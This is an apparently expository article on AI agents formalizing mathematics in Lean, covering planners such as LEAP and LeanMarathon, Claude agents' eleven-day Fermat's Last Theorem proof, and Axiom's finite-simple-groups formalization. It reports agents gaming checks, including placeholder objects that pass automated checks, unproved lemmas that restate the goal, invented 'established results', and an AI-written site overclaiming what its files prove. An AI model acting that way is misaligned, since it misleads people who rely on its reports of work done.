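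The planner also had trouble finding the main idea. Goedel-Architect failed on nine problems in every one of 4 to 12 runs, but solved all nine when given ordinary-language proofs from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model. Chung and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck on these problems was working out the graph from the formal statement alone. With ordinary-language proofs from DeepSeek models and up to four attempts, the PutnamBench total rose to 597.

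### Keeping several plans at once

Goedel-Architect keeps one blueprint and rewrites it, while *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps alternative plans in an AND-OR graph. Each goal is an OR node because any one successful plan proves it, and each plan is an AND node because every lemma in it must be proved.

In the primes example, the goal `prime_above` could have two plans below it. One needs `has_prime_factor` and `not_dvd`, and the other needs only the lemma that there are arbitrarily large primes ending in 7. If the second plan stalls, LEAP can return to the first and keep everything it has proved. Two plans that need the same lemma share its node.

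LEAP first tries to prove a goal directly and makes a plan only if that fails. Lean checks that the proposed lemmas imply the goal, and a language model then judges whether they make the problem easier. Kung and colleagues removed this second check on the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition. LEAP had solved the problem in two runs, but without the check it failed in eight. In one failed run, it unfolded the definitions in a goal to get a new lemma, then folded them back to get a second lemma, which was the original goal under a different name. Lean accepted every step, and LEAP could repeat the cycle until its budget ran out.

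Two other comparisons used a new set of olympiad problems, 30 basic and 30 advanced, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model. LEAP solved 25 basic and 17 advanced problems when plans could share lemmas, and 22 and 12 when they could not. The part of LEAP that tries to prove a goal directly solved only 11 of the basic problems on its own, even with up to 20 rounds of corrections from Lean. That suggests decomposition helped a good deal, although the full system also had two runs and a much larger budget. On the 2025 Putnam competition, LEAP solved all 12 problems in 822 minutes total. Two other systems had also solved all 12, in 2,682 and 3,889 minutes, but they used different models.

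### Limiting what each agent may change

LeanMarathon, which formalizes whole research papers, focuses more on keeping one agent from spoiling another's work. For example, an agent that can't prove a lemma may weaken the statement even though a later proof relies on the original version. LeanMarathon therefore divides the work among four kinds of agent with different permissions.

| Agent | Task | Sees the paper | May edit |
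|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprinter | Write the first blueprint | Yes | The whole blueprint, but without proofs |
| Target-Reviewer | Compare the main formal statements with the intended ones | No | Nothing |
| Worker | Prove one lemma whose dependencies already have proofs | No | That lemma's proof and explanation, and new helper lemmas just before it |
| Refiner | Repair faulty statements and dependencies | Yes | The connected part of the graph with the fault |

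A Worker cannot change the formal statement it has to prove, because the editing tool rejects the attempt. Before looking for a proof, the Worker checks whether the statement matches its explanation and the lemmas that depend on it, then looks for a simple counterexample. It reports any fault it finds to the Refiner. Many Workers can run at once because their editable regions don't overlap. In three runs, LeanMarathon merged 135 of their contributions without conflict.

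The runs covered two 2026 papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agents, all using GPT-5.5, proved all seven target theorems, and 258 lemmas and theorems in total. The runs cost $189, $257 and $624 at list prices. In the most expensive run, the Refiner recorded 32 faulty areas of the graph and attributed 26 to the blueprint and 6 to gaps in the paper. One theorem whose proof took about 62 lines on paper needed roughly 84 nodes, including 22 for the words "an induction gives". In another run, a Worker found a real gap in a published proof, and the Refiner repaired it.

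An earlier version of LeanMarathon had failed on one of the same papers. After about twelve days and eight restarts, it had written 12,910 lines of Lean, but 26 statements were still unproved and it had proved none of the main theorems. Zhang and colleagues then let the Refiner see the paper, because without it the Refiner had invented lemmas that led away from the published argument. Workers had also often rejected lemmas whose proofs they estimated would be too long, and the new version didn't allow this. It finished in about three days with 8,513 lines. Both versions had a blueprint, so the improvement came from how the system repaired it, but the comparison can't show how much each change mattered because they were made together.

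Permissions did not help when the necessary theory was missing. LeanMarathon also tried to formalize OpenAI's disproof of another Erdős conjecture. The disproof depends on algebraic number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The agents replaced the number field, a central object in the proof, with a record of placeholder values. The code passed every automatic check, but later steps needed an actual number field, so the run stalled.

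### Do strong models need a plan from outside?

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) compares an elaborate proving agent with a very simple one. The elaborate agent has ten subagents that share a collection of partial proofs. Other models rank the proofs, and AlphaProof, a specialized prover, tries to fill the gaps. This agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. The simple agent alternates between writing Lean and reading the compiler's errors, and its subagents share nothing.

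The basic agent also solved all nine. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, but about twice as expensive on the rest. The researchers had expected the simple design to do worse, and they credit its success to improvements in language models as well as Lean's feedback. Versions of the basic agent with smaller models solved none of the nine. However, the test included only problems that the elaborate agent had already solved, so it doesn't show how many of the 353 the basic agent would have solved by itself.

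The failures were familiar. In the best partial proofs of unsolved problems, the elaborate agent often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when told not to. Some partial proofs also relied on "established results" that did not exist.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), published on 30 October, gives stronger evidence for simple systems. Its program, also called h1, gives a model good access to Lean and keeps it working until it finds a proof or the money runs out. After each failed round, the model summarizes its progress and continues. The program doesn't require it to make a plan or split the problem. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model Goedel-Architect had used, h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems in one run each. Goedel-Architect's best total was 597, with informal proofs and up to four attempts. h1 cost an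 estimated $1.08 a problem, and Goedel-Architect an estimated $1.47.

The unplanned agent in Goedel-Architect's earlier comparison solved 54.5% of its problems, while h1 solved 89% of the full benchmark with the same model and no prescribed plan. Moalla and colleagues attribute much of the difference between simple systems to practical matters, such as whether the model can edit part of a proof without rewriting all of it. The blueprint therefore deserves less credit for Goedel-Architect's advantage, because a weak interface had made planning look more necessary than it was. On five of the Erdős problems, h1 also did better than the elaborate agent from May, at a lower cost and with the same model.

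But h1 lets the model introduce lemmas, and one of its accepted proofs was 7,124 lines long, which would be hard to write without them. Even the basic agent from May can add helper lemmas. The results are therefore evidence against making a strong model follow someone else's procedure for splitting a problem, but much weaker evidence against splitting the problem at all. They also cover only single theorems. Nobody has yet compared h1 with LeanMarathon on a whole paper, or on a project as large as Fermat's Last Theorem, which a team of Claude agents has formalized.

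A shared graph also helps people in ways that a benchmark doesn't measure. Many provers can work on separate nodes at once, whereas one h1 attempt ran for 95 hours. Mathematicians who worked with Tsoukalas and colleagues found even failed attempts helpful, because they could go straight to the unproved statements without rechecking the rest.

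## Fermat's Last Theorem: a human project and a team of AI agents

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is an integer greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles spent about a year repairing it, partly with Richard Taylor. The proof appeared in 1995. It relies on so much earlier number theory that formalizing it means formalizing thousands of pages.

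Two groups have divided the work of formally proving Fermat's Last Theorem in very different ways. Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London started in 2024, has funding until 2029 and initially aims to prove only part of the argument. In August 2026, dozens of agents running one of Anthropic's Claude models proved all of it in eleven days.

### From a counterexample to a contradiction

The proof assumes that the theorem is false. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p, then the equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) defines an elliptic curve, which mathematicians call the Frey curve. An elliptic curve is modular if the numbers of points it has modulo different primes match the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetrical function. Each modular form has a level, a whole number that describes its symmetries. In outline, the argument has four steps:

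1. Barry Mazur's work shows that the Frey curve's points of order p cannot be split up in a certain way.
2. Wiles and Taylor's work shows that the Frey curve is modular. Their argument starts from a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell about the prime 3, and sometimes has to switch to the prime 5.
3. Kenneth Ribet's theorem then gives a modular form of level 2.
4. No modular form of the required kind has level 2, so the counterexample cannot exist.

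This outline is already a small dependency graph, but Mathlib lacked most of the objects in it, including modular curves and the tools for studying them.

### Buzzard's route

Buzzard promised his funder, a British research council, that he would reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. He can assume those results without proof for now. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the project's own description, credits the route almost entirely to Taylor, who planned it in discussions with Buzzard. The route is a modern variant of the original proof that avoids the theorems of Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet. It should produce a general theorem about modularity as well as the special case needed for Fermat's Last Theorem.

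People review every change to the code and move the generally useful parts into Mathlib as they go. The blueprint for the first phase is 86 pages long. According to its introduction, *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* did not yet contain even a sketch of the whole proof when the introduction was written.

Progress on a project like this is hard to measure. *Verification Overview*, an undated outside count, gives 1,659 proved theorems in the code and only 29 with a `sorry`. That 98% completion rate covers only statements already written in Lean, and nobody had written any for much of the proof.

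### Why the first attempts with agents failed

Anthropic's agents did not succeed at first either. According to Anthropic, they made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, adds that they duplicated work. Excluding automatically generated lines, code from these attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof.

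The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a website for formalizing mathematics. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia, built it with colleagues. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* why they did not let agents fill in the `sorry`s in a shared set of files. When one agent changes a proof, Lean recompiles every file that depends on it, even if the statement stays the same. Agents working in the same files also interfere with each other. A person or coordinating agent then has to merge the changes one at a time, so a large team of agents ends up waiting.

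On Prove2Me, each theorem has a card with a formal statement, the definitions it needs and a description in ordinary language. Nobody can change the statement after publication. Agents write proofs in separate files instead of editing shared ones, and one theorem can have several proofs. A proof may import other theorems from the site, including ones that nobody has proved yet, and Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch. Ana's proof that there is a prime above n would be a proof-sketch, because it relies on the lemmas she left to Bo and Cem. Bo could prove his lemma without downloading her file, and the site would mark her theorem as proved once he and Cem had both finished.

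Agents can also submit a disproof, which is a proof of a statement's negation. If someone had left the word "prime" out of Bo's lemma, he could have disproved it with the number 1 and moved on, whereas an ordinary `sorry` would have stayed open with no explanation. A disproof exposed a missing condition when contributors formalized the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about the corners of a many-dimensional cube. One agent's proof-sketch imported a lemma that another agent disproved. The first agent posted a new version with the missing boundary condition, which completed that branch of the proof.

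The site also asks a person to check the main statements of each project, but not the lemmas that agents add. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement at the top, and the agents wrote all the other statements.

Prove2Me's contribution to the success is hard to judge. Anthropic has not published a comparison of the same model attempting the theorem with and without it, and most of the people who credit the platform built it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own results. Six agents on two consumer subscriptions wrote 151,000 lines of Lean for a textbook in 13 days, while an earlier team of 30,000 agents had written 130,000 lines for another textbook for about $100,000, but the six agents also used newer models. Still, a strong model with no shared graph failed on a proof of this size, at least as Anthropic had set it up. The h1 program had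 done very well without a prescribed plan, but only on one theorem at a time, where agents have much less to keep track of.

### Eleven days in August

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes a dated log of the run, with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Claude chose most of the excerpts, and Anthropic has not checked the mathematics in them. The log is therefore good evidence of what kinds of problems came up, but not of how often they did.

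| Day | What the agents had finished |
|---|---|
| 1 (7 August) | The existence of Taylor–Wiles primes, which the modularity argument needs |
| 2 | About 2,100 theorems, including the switch from the prime 3 to the prime 5 |
| 5 | The case of Mazur's theorem that the proof needs |
| 6 | More than 10,000 theorems |
| 8 | The central step of Ribet's argument |
| 11 (17 August) | The case of Langlands–Tunnell in the morning, and everything else by about 10 pm |

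On day 7 the number of proved theorems in the graph fell because the agents had rewired the graph, and some of the theorems they had proved no longer led to the final one. So the plan was still changing more than halfway through the run. Very little of the finished work was wasted, however. The final proof uses 29,511 of the about 30,300 theorems the agents proved.

The end came suddenly because so many proof-sketches were already in place. On the last evening, Ribet's theorem and the main modularity argument each still depended on open statements. At 10 pm an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the site marked both results and Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

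### False lemmas and wrong estimates

Before working on a statement, the agents usually had other agents check that it was true, and they caught several false ones this way. On day 9, for example, an agent found a false statement in one branch of the proof at 10:10 am. By 12:54 pm the agents had corrected it and proved the entire branch.

The reviewers made mistakes too. On the morning of day 11, one of them, a Claude agent, reported that it had approved a false lemma. Another agent had found a counterexample by working out a case that the reviewer had "argued instead of computed". No agent had yet written a proof based on the lemma.

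That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to a second lemma that had passed review. The reviewer had assumed that if r times F equals r times G, then F equals G, where F and G are maps to an object whose points can be added. This cancellation can fail. On a clock face, for instance, doubling 3 o'clock and doubling 9 o'clock both give 6 o'clock. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction. Less than three hours earlier, Claude had made a similar wrong cancellation while writing its own statements, but noticed it immediately.

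A false lemma could not have made the final proof wrong, since Lean would not have accepted a proof of it. But it could have wasted a lot of the agents' time and forced them to redo any proof-sketch that relied on it. The reviews mainly helped avoid such delays, so it mattered less that they were unreliable.

The agents also estimated how long open statements would take to prove, and their estimates were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. On day 4, Claude looked at a lemma that another agent expected to take a few days and saw that the proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. A shortcut worked for the Frey curve but not for every elliptic curve the lemma covered. Whoever wrote the lemma had made it much harder to prove by stating it more generally than Fermat's Last Theorem required.

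On day 10, an agent took over a step in the Langlands–Tunnell argument that others had estimated would take weeks. It finished in two hours and sixteen minutes with a 7,300-line proof, which the site accepted on the first try. The agent said this was mostly because one of its earlier proofs "already contained the hard representation theory in disguise". The agents had also overestimated the time needed for the rest of Mazur's theorem. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for it, but they finished that evening.

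The difficulty of a node depended on its exact wording and on what the agents had already proved, and both kept changing. On day 9, an agent found what it considered a beautiful argument for one lemma by counting the zeros of a function on a circle, but it returned to its original plan because nobody had formalized the necessary way of counting. The next day, an agent replaced a hard statement about modular forms with an algebraic version that it could prove with the tools already on the site. This is a reason to let workers revise a plan as they go, since fixing every statement and estimate on day 1 would have misdirected a lot of effort.

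Because the agents worked in small pieces, they could finish a major theorem without knowing which proof they had given. After they had proved the needed case of Mazur's theorem, a human reviewer commented on the argument. Claude then read back through the finished statements and worked out that they followed a proof Mazur published in 1977, not the 1978 argument that it thought people usually cite. Commelin had gradually come to understand all of Scholze's proof by working on it, but Anthropic's log contains no sign that any single agent understood all of this one.

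### What people and the literature supplied

People wrote no mathematics or Lean during the run apart from the statement of the theorem. They sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Anthropic quotes two of Peng's instructions, "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". These short instructions came from someone who could see which parts of the graph mattered. People also made the most important organizational decision, which was to move the agents to Prove2Me.

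The agents got the main ideas from the literature, following Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof and the original papers. They took the opening reduction from Buzzard's blueprint and adapted 106 files from his project and from an earlier formalization of the theorem for regular primes. The regular-prime formalization was useful because the agents' argument about Frey curves only works for primes from 17 upwards, as Buzzard explains in his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026), and all the smaller odd primes are regular.

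Buzzard thinks that the formalization faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing to it mathematically. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was correct. But papers written for experts leave out a great deal, which the agents had to supply, and sometimes they also had to change the method. On day 5, an agent got stuck while using sheaves, a standard tool of modern geometry, to study a curve made of two lines glued together at several points. It got around this by recognizing that it could use a theorem of John Milnor's about gluing algebraic objects, which an expert would know.

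The agents also tailored many statements to this proof. In September, *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compared parts of the code with the papers, using one AI agent to look for differences and a second to challenge its findings. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular elliptic curve by several equivalent geometric properties, while the Lean definition requires only that a modular form have the right coefficients. Asher's agents could not find a formal proof connecting the two. Other statements apply only to Frey curves. None of the differences Asher investigated turned out to be a mathematical error, and they don't affect Fermat's Last Theorem itself, whose statement mentions only whole numbers. But they limit what else people can use the code for.

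### From "proved" on the site to a proof of the whole

At 10:25 pm on the last day, a person on the team asked in the chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. A Claude agent answered that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The caution was justified because Prove2Me had never compiled the proof as a whole. It compiled each theorem's proof separately, with placeholders for the theorems it imported, and marked a theorem as proved once everything it depended on was proved. An error in the site's software could therefore have let through a mismatched statement, a circular chain of proofs or an extra axiom, even if each proof looked fine on its own.

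The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source, outside the site. A day later it built the whole proof as a single Lean project, a job the Claude agent had expected to take about a week. This build fails if the final theorem relies on a `sorry` or anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It also derives Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version.

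The team then ran two checkers that other people had written. Comparator confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in a separate reference file, and rechecked the entire proof with Lean's kernel. Nanoda, a second kernel written independently in the programming language Rust, also accepted the proof. Anthropic had modified nanoda slightly to speed it up, but says the changes did not affect its rules.

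Anthropic also asked Buzzard to look at the code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he recalls first putting it in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He then compiled it and ran comparator himself, and the proof passed.

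Anyone with access to a very large computer can verify the proof without trusting Anthropic. A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 cores. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) reports that comparator needs another 15 hours and up to 300 gigabytes of memory.

### What it cost to work in isolation

The finished proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. The agents produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. Anthropic has not said what this cost. Buzzard, who received about £1 million for five years, wonders whether the company spent more than he did.

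Much of the length is repetition. Agents could search for and import any theorem with its own card, but the proof files also contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas, around 18 per theorem, that are local to a single file and that other agents usually could not import. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another proof file. About a fifth of the lines in these files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

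The files are also unusually small. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's main developers, found that the median file has 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib. He thinks this is probably because Prove2Me gives each theorem its own file and keeps statements separate from proofs.

The isolation also made the code fragile, although it was partly meant to keep each proof stable. Lean's tactics use whatever simplification rules are available, so a new rule in one place can break a proof somewhere else. To prevent this, the site's generated code turns off many of these rules at the start of each file, and these opening sections make up 31% of the project by size. Yet when the team moved to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib, it had to change 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files and repair 5,672 of those individually.

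Two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with Buzzard's project. Claude answered that the same kernel checks both, so they don't differ in correctness. It described its own work as a finished proof in machine-written files, and Buzzard's as an unfinished library that people can read, reuse and maintain. The published code has no comments because the team removed the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Its versions of Mazur's and Ribet's theorems cover only the cases needed for Fermat. Theorems in Mathlib are meant to be general, and contributors must understand any AI-written code they submit. Mathlib also had more than 2,600 contributions waiting in mid-2026. Claude suggested that people could instead use the files as a reference while writing proper versions for Mathlib.

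These problems come largely from the design that let dozens of agents work at once. The agents did not need to agree on a common set of small lemmas or wait for someone to approve them. Buzzard's contributors must agree, which slows them down, but other people can use what they write.

### Should mathematicians formalize everything now?

Formalizing mathematics with AI became much easier during 2026. In October, Armstrong (2026) reported in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that he and his collaborators had formalized a 145-page paper of his in about 36 hours. In April, he had not expected to formalize his own papers by the end of the year.

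On 16 October, seven Lean experts argued against rushing to formalize all known mathematics, as some enthusiasts now want to do. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal and expect AI to do much of the work. But Avigad had said of sphere packing that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubts is worth little by itself, and the seven say the same of Fermat's Last Theorem. People have to use the proof, for instance to generalize the theorem, connect it to other subjects or find better definitions. The seven think the Fermat code probably has little lasting value. The sphere-packing volunteers eventually threw away the code Gauss had written for them, because cleaning it up was more trouble than it was worth, and started again with plenty of help from AI.

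They go further and argue that a bad formalization is worse than none. This is less obvious, since people can ignore bad code, and the sphere-packing volunteers did discard theirs. Their argument about incentives is stronger. If a company can announce that a subject is finished, careful work on it may no longer attract funding or students, and they fear this could set the field back by decades. Buzzard has not stopped, though. He also promised to add basic objects of number theory to Mathlib and to write a document in which people can explore the modern proof, and he does not expect Anthropic to do either.

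Filippo Nuccio, who worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment and now helps maintain Mathlib, gives another reason to take time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), he argues that mathematicians understand a subject better by formalizing it, and that their code records what they have understood. Thirteen million lines that no person wrote, and that hardly anyone will read, record little understanding in this sense. Avigad and colleagues also want more work on statements and definitions. One project they describe, according to Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, is the Annals Challenge, whose contributors state the theorems of a leading journal in Lean without proving them.

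Less than three weeks before the October post, Asher had argued for going ahead. He thinks machines will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and that other machines will be able to build only on the parts that someone has formalized. His example is OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. The new argument is short, but formalizing it in Lean took about 33,000 lines in a version that assumed two results from class field theory, and 1.2 million in a version that assumed nothing. Asher wants mathematicians to formalize such background once, so that new projects can reuse it. If he is right, correct code can be useful even when people can't read it.

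But this argument gives little support to the Fermat code. Asher himself found that the code would be hard to build on, because it proves so many results only in special cases. He wants a single library in which each concept has one definition, and the seven authors want something similar. They disagree with him mainly about how fast people can build it without ruining it.

A correct formal proof is clearly valuable by itself when people doubt a theorem. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, suggests that mathematicians formalize their own proofs when they are unsure of them, as Scholze did. Anthropic argues that formal proofs may be the only practical way to keep up with the mathematics AI systems produce. Avigad and colleagues accept this in at least one case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become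 infinite in finite time. Its written proof was mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that the result was correct.

Formalization may also settle doubts about older work. Buzzard has long worried about gaps in the literature on the Langlands program, a large part of modern number theory, because some papers rely on results that are only "known to the experts". He is excited about the Fermat proof largely because the same methods could soon show whether his worries are justified.

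## The classification of finite simple groups: checking that the right theorem was proved

Kevin Buzzard hopes that AI systems will settle doubts about old and difficult papers, and they have begun to do so for one very long proof. On 26 October 2026 Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its agents found that one published argument had been wrong for forty years. They wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean, which nobody is likely to read. But somebody has to check that the final theorem states the classification, and that statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

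### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same as before. Two of these rotations in a row give another of the 24, and each has a reverse. Finite groups break down into simple groups much as whole numbers break down into primes. The cube's rotations break down into three groups of two elements and one of three, while the 60 rotations of a dodecahedron already form a simple group. According to the classification, every finite simple group is one of the following:

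- a cyclic group of prime order, like the rotations of a regular pentagon;
- an alternating group on at least five symbols, like the rotations of a dodecahedron;
- a member of one of sixteen infinite families, the groups of Lie type;
- one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

The hard part is proving that no finite simple group is missing from the list. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives its length as roughly 15,000 pages, though Scientific American (2015) notes that some people put it closer to 10,000. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, but it had a gap that was not filled until 2004, which took another 1,221 pages.

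Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed dozens of agents for 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents were given an initial blueprint with 108 milestones, which drew on 139 papers and books. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), these milestones became about 380 smaller tasks. The finished project lists 100 milestones and 715 papers and books, so the plan must have changed a good deal.

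The project credits 31 people, with one listed as principal investigator, 26 as engineers and eight as mathematicians. Four are listed as both engineers and mathematicians. Bhavik Mehta, one of the four core contributors, had volunteered on the Liquid Tensor Experiment and PFR. Axiom's agents started with a plan, unlike the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

### An argument that was wrong for forty years

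The agents found many errors in the published proof. Most were typos, mistakes in tables or missing hypotheses, but Axiom counts 34 places where the formal proof had to depart from the literature in a noteworthy way. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification.

John Walter published the proof in question in 1986. It relies on the claim that a certain operation on a certain class of groups never leads outside the class. The claim is false, and 虎嗅网 gives the counterexample as PSL₂(49), a simple group with 58,800 elements. Axiom then worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, to prove a new result, "Preservation of simple tops", which fills the gap. They used ideas that Solomon had published in 1976. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

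Scholze had feared this kind of mistake in his own work. Other people had cited the theorem as a black box for decades, and few had a reason to recheck its proof. The agents could not skip that check, because Lean would not accept a proof that used the false claim.

### A short statement with long definitions

The formal statement of the classification is only a few lines long. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) presented a version that he and his colleagues wrote in Lean, using an axiom to leave out all the proofs. It states that every finite simple group is of one of the kinds on the list. Mathlib defines "finite" and "simple", but each sporadic group needs its own definition.

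Van Doorn's team often used a presentation, which describes a group by a few basic moves and rules about them. Suppose the moves are a and b, and doing a twice, b three times, or "a then b" five times changes nothing. These rules give the 60 rotations of the dodecahedron. If someone types 4 instead of 5, the rules give the 24 rotations of the cube, which do not form a simple group. Lean accepts both definitions, since both describe a group. The definitions of the sporadic groups are far more complicated, and few people would notice a wrong digit.

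Axiom's statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written Lean code. People decide what goes in, but don't aim to curate it as carefully as Mathlib. Buzzard reported on his Xena blog that the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 other files. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, or one line for every 7,700 lines of proof. An expert could read all 5,600, but in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

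He thinks that by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If a mistake in a definition had replaced one of the sporadic groups with some other group, the list would be missing a finite simple group. The statement would then be false, and the agents could not have proved it. The proof therefore rules out a list that omits a finite simple group.

It does not rule out a list that is too long. If the list included an extra group by mistake, the statement would still be true. If the definition of "Lie type" were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivial. That is unlikely, given that the agents needed 43.1 million lines to prove it, but a smaller number of extra groups could go unnoticed.

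One remedy is to prove the converse, that everything on the list belongs there. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes another project aimed at the classification, which does this for the Bender–Suzuki theorem. The theorem says that the simple groups with a certain kind of subgroup all belong to three families of matrix groups. The formal version is an equivalence, so adding an extra family to the list would make the converse false. The same project proves that every finite group of odd order is solvable, a statement that is much easier to check because Mathlib defines every term in it.

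*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds fifteen of the sporadic groups from codes, lattices and other objects, and proves how many elements each has and that each is simple. If someone proved that these groups are the same as the ones in Tau Ceti, a mistake would have to be in both places to go unnoticed. The other eleven sporadic groups, including the largest, would still be unchecked.

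### A "Fermat's Last Theorem" that is false

Buzzard illustrates unfaithful statements with a definition that he calls `FermatsLastTheorem`. It comes to this:

```
∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because its author forgot to say that a, b and c are positive. Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone added the conditions that a and b are positive and that c is smaller than a. Then cⁿ is always less than aⁿ, so the statement is true and takes a few lines to prove. A reader who saw only the name and the green tick would think this was Fermat's Last Theorem.

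Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that reading Lean well enough to spot such things is much easier than writing proofs in it. They taught their colleagues with a game in which a language model wrote two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and the players had to find the faithful one.

### Buzzard's four questions

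Buzzard wrote his post because of a large release of AI-generated mathematics. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published 722 articles with new results from many areas of mathematics on 6 October 2026. About 45% of them came with some Lean code. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer pointed out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

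Buzzard suggests four questions that people should ask before they believe a claim of this kind:

1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

A Lean expert can usually compare the statements quickly, but not when Mathlib lacks the definitions. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, not counting any proof. The developers of Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization largely avoid this difficulty by choosing problems whose statements need only Mathlib and perhaps a page of extra definitions.

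In OpenAI's release, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, so a reader who assumes that it does would be misled. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive but which is not the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some formalizations were complete.

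Buzzard had to borrow a much bigger computer to compile the Fermat proof. Code that compiles may still fail to prove the advertised statement, for example if it adds an axiom or if an imported file changes what a word in the statement means. The comparator tool is designed to catch this. Buzzard has no reason to think OpenAI's code would fail any of these tests, but in November nobody had run them systematically.

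AI agents checked the 26 Lean files behind Artificial Wasteland, a website written by instances of an AI model. The site's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file in its current form. Two of the files had stopped compiling under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems depended on a standard axiom that the site had said they did not use. The most common problem was that the site claimed more than the files prove, which no kernel can detect. Thirteen sentences did this, and the agents listed another twenty for later review. The sample is small and the readers, like the site's writers, were AI, but the site clearly made inaccurate claims about files that all six kernels accepted.

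### Does anyone need to read the lemmas?

Axiom's proof has about two million declarations, too many for people to check that each one means what it should. Chen and colleagues argue that people need to check only the main statement and its definitions, because a badly stated lemma either goes unproved, as Bo's did, or doesn't make the main theorem any less true.

Walter's mistake supports this. Nobody had to notice that a formal version of his closure claim was false, because the agents would have got stuck on it. In several situations, however, somebody does need to read the intermediate steps.

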